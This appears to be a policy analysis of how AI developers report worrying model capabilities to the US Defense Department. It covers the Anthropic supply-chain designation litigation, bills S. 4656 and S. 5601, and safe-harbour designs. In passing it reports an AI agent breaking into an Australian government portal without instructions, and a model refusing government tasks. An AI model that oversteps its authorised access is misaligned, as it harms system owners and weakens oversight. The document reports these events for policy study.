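This episode supports the fear that a finding can take a model off the market before anyone has properly compared it with others. It does not show that the government punished Anthropic for reporting, because the finding came from another company. It also counts against deliberately not testing, since Anthropic would have been no safer if it had never looked for the same weakness. A company that has already compared its model with weaker ones can at least respond to such a finding quickly, though in June the comparison did not prevent the shutdown.

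### The supply chain designation

The dispute over the supply chain designation began in autumn 2025, when DoD asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

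Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gave the reasoning in a four-page memorandum. He objected to Anthropic's contract terms and complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

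That ruling left the second designation in place, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did so by training restrictions into Claude, and that its motive was irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority also found no causal link between the designation and Anthropic's public criticism, whereas the California court had found retaliation.

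On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, DoD can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in DoD work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

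A capability report did not cause this dispute. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before giving anyone outside the company access. The government responded by discussing how the two sides could work together, and the NSA reportedly began using the model. This is some evidence that a company can disclose a worrying capability, even during a bitter dispute, without provoking a new penalty.

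The case does show that a company's candid statements can be used as evidence in a dispute about something else. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. It also cited occasions when a model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned group cited the company's warnings about frontier AI when urging the court not to rehear the case. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry about a test report stating, for example, that a model declined 12% of military requests.

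S. 4656 would add to that worry, because initial reports would go to the office Michael held when he wrote his memorandum. A company would have to send its most worrying test results to that office even during a contract dispute with it.

Seventeen former officials argue in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard DoD dislikes can lead to a designation. A developer might respond by building fewer safeguards, and might also stop recording how well the remaining ones work.

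### How to reduce the incentive to stay ignorant

Congress or DoD could require developers to run specified tests and hand over every result. A company would then gain nothing by avoiding those tests, and DoD would have a baseline for judging later findings. But a company could still test badly, by using a poor harness or stopping too early, so the rule would have to specify the test conditions and let DoD repeat some tests. Required tests also cannot cover capabilities that nobody has thought of, so DoD still needs companies to explore freely and report what they find.

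A rule could also limit what the government does with a report. The confidentiality provisions in S. 4656 do not stop an official from using a report in a contract dispute. The 2022 cyber reporting law goes further and generally forbids agencies to take regulatory action against a company using information they obtained solely from its incident report. An equivalent rule for AI would still let the government act on the same facts if they came from another source, as they did in June.

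Aviation has a more generous system. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. The regulator does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers, because there are so few that an official could probably recognise the company from its test results.

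Any safe harbour should stop DoD from treating a prompt, honest report as grounds for debarment, and should require it to hear the company's response before imposing any lasting exclusion. DoD must still be free to postpone an update or disconnect an agent because of the reported findings. A company should lose the protection if it concealed the finding before reporting it or lied in the report.

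Giving competitors the same duties would reduce the commercial cost of reporting. If one developer reports a cyber skill and delays release while its rival releases a similar model without testing it, the company that reported loses customers and DoD learns about only one of the two models. S. 4656 would cover only companies that supply frontier models to DoD, and S. 5601 only the largest AI contractors. A national duty would be fairer if it also covered developers without government contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reports of AI-related incidents. Their answers are consistent with wanting competitors to carry the same burden, although it is easy to support a rule in principle.

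Mandatory testing combined with limits on how officials use the results looks like the best approach, because it addresses both companies' incentive not to find out what their models can do and their fear of reprisal if they report it. Neither measure would have helped Anthropic much in June, when the finding came from outside the company and the government acted within hours.

### Whether the government can use what it receives

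In Australia, the response was still slow after OpenAI finally sent its notice. The email went to an address that Services Australia had set up for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact "low", and took the portal offline that evening, more than five days after the email arrived.

The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Information Age also reports that the minister was told in a briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications. Within weeks, the breach had prompted a taskforce and a review of government systems. Staff who treated the email as a report of an ordinary software flaw had a reason to rate it low, because they found no evidence that anyone had lost personal data. They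 were slower to see why it mattered that an AI agent had broken in without instructions.

DoD's own oversight of AI has weaknesses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, describes the department's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in military AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. DoD agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October.

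The division is part of CDAO, which would receive copies of reports under S. 4656, but the bill does not make the division responsible for reading them. If it did, and each report took 40 hours of expert work, three people working about 1,700 hours a year could handle roughly 127 reports a year, provided they did nothing else. That is about 16 from each of the eight companies on DoD's classified networks. Unfiltered alerts from one company could exceed the 127 total in a month.

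DoD has also cut the office that independently tests its weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, although staffing later partly recovered. GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued. Without the cuts, the office might have helped judge whether a model's new ability affected a weapon that used it.

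Other parts of the government can respond quickly. In June's dispute, CAISI, the US body that tests frontier models, checked Anthropic's new safeguard against the Amazon technique before the export controls ended. DoD and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. These teams could repeat a developer's test and advise on the result if they received the reports.

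Whoever receives the reports also needs authority to act on them. At minimum, DoD should name an official on duty every day who can hold back a model update or remove a tool while the experts investigate. A January strategy calls for faster adoption of AI across the department, and Hegseth said the same month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". An official who delays a popular system because of an unverified report may therefore face more criticism than one who does nothing. S. 4656 would counter some of that pressure by requiring the Secretary to tell the Armed Services committees about each report within seven days, so members of Congress could ask what DoD had done about it.
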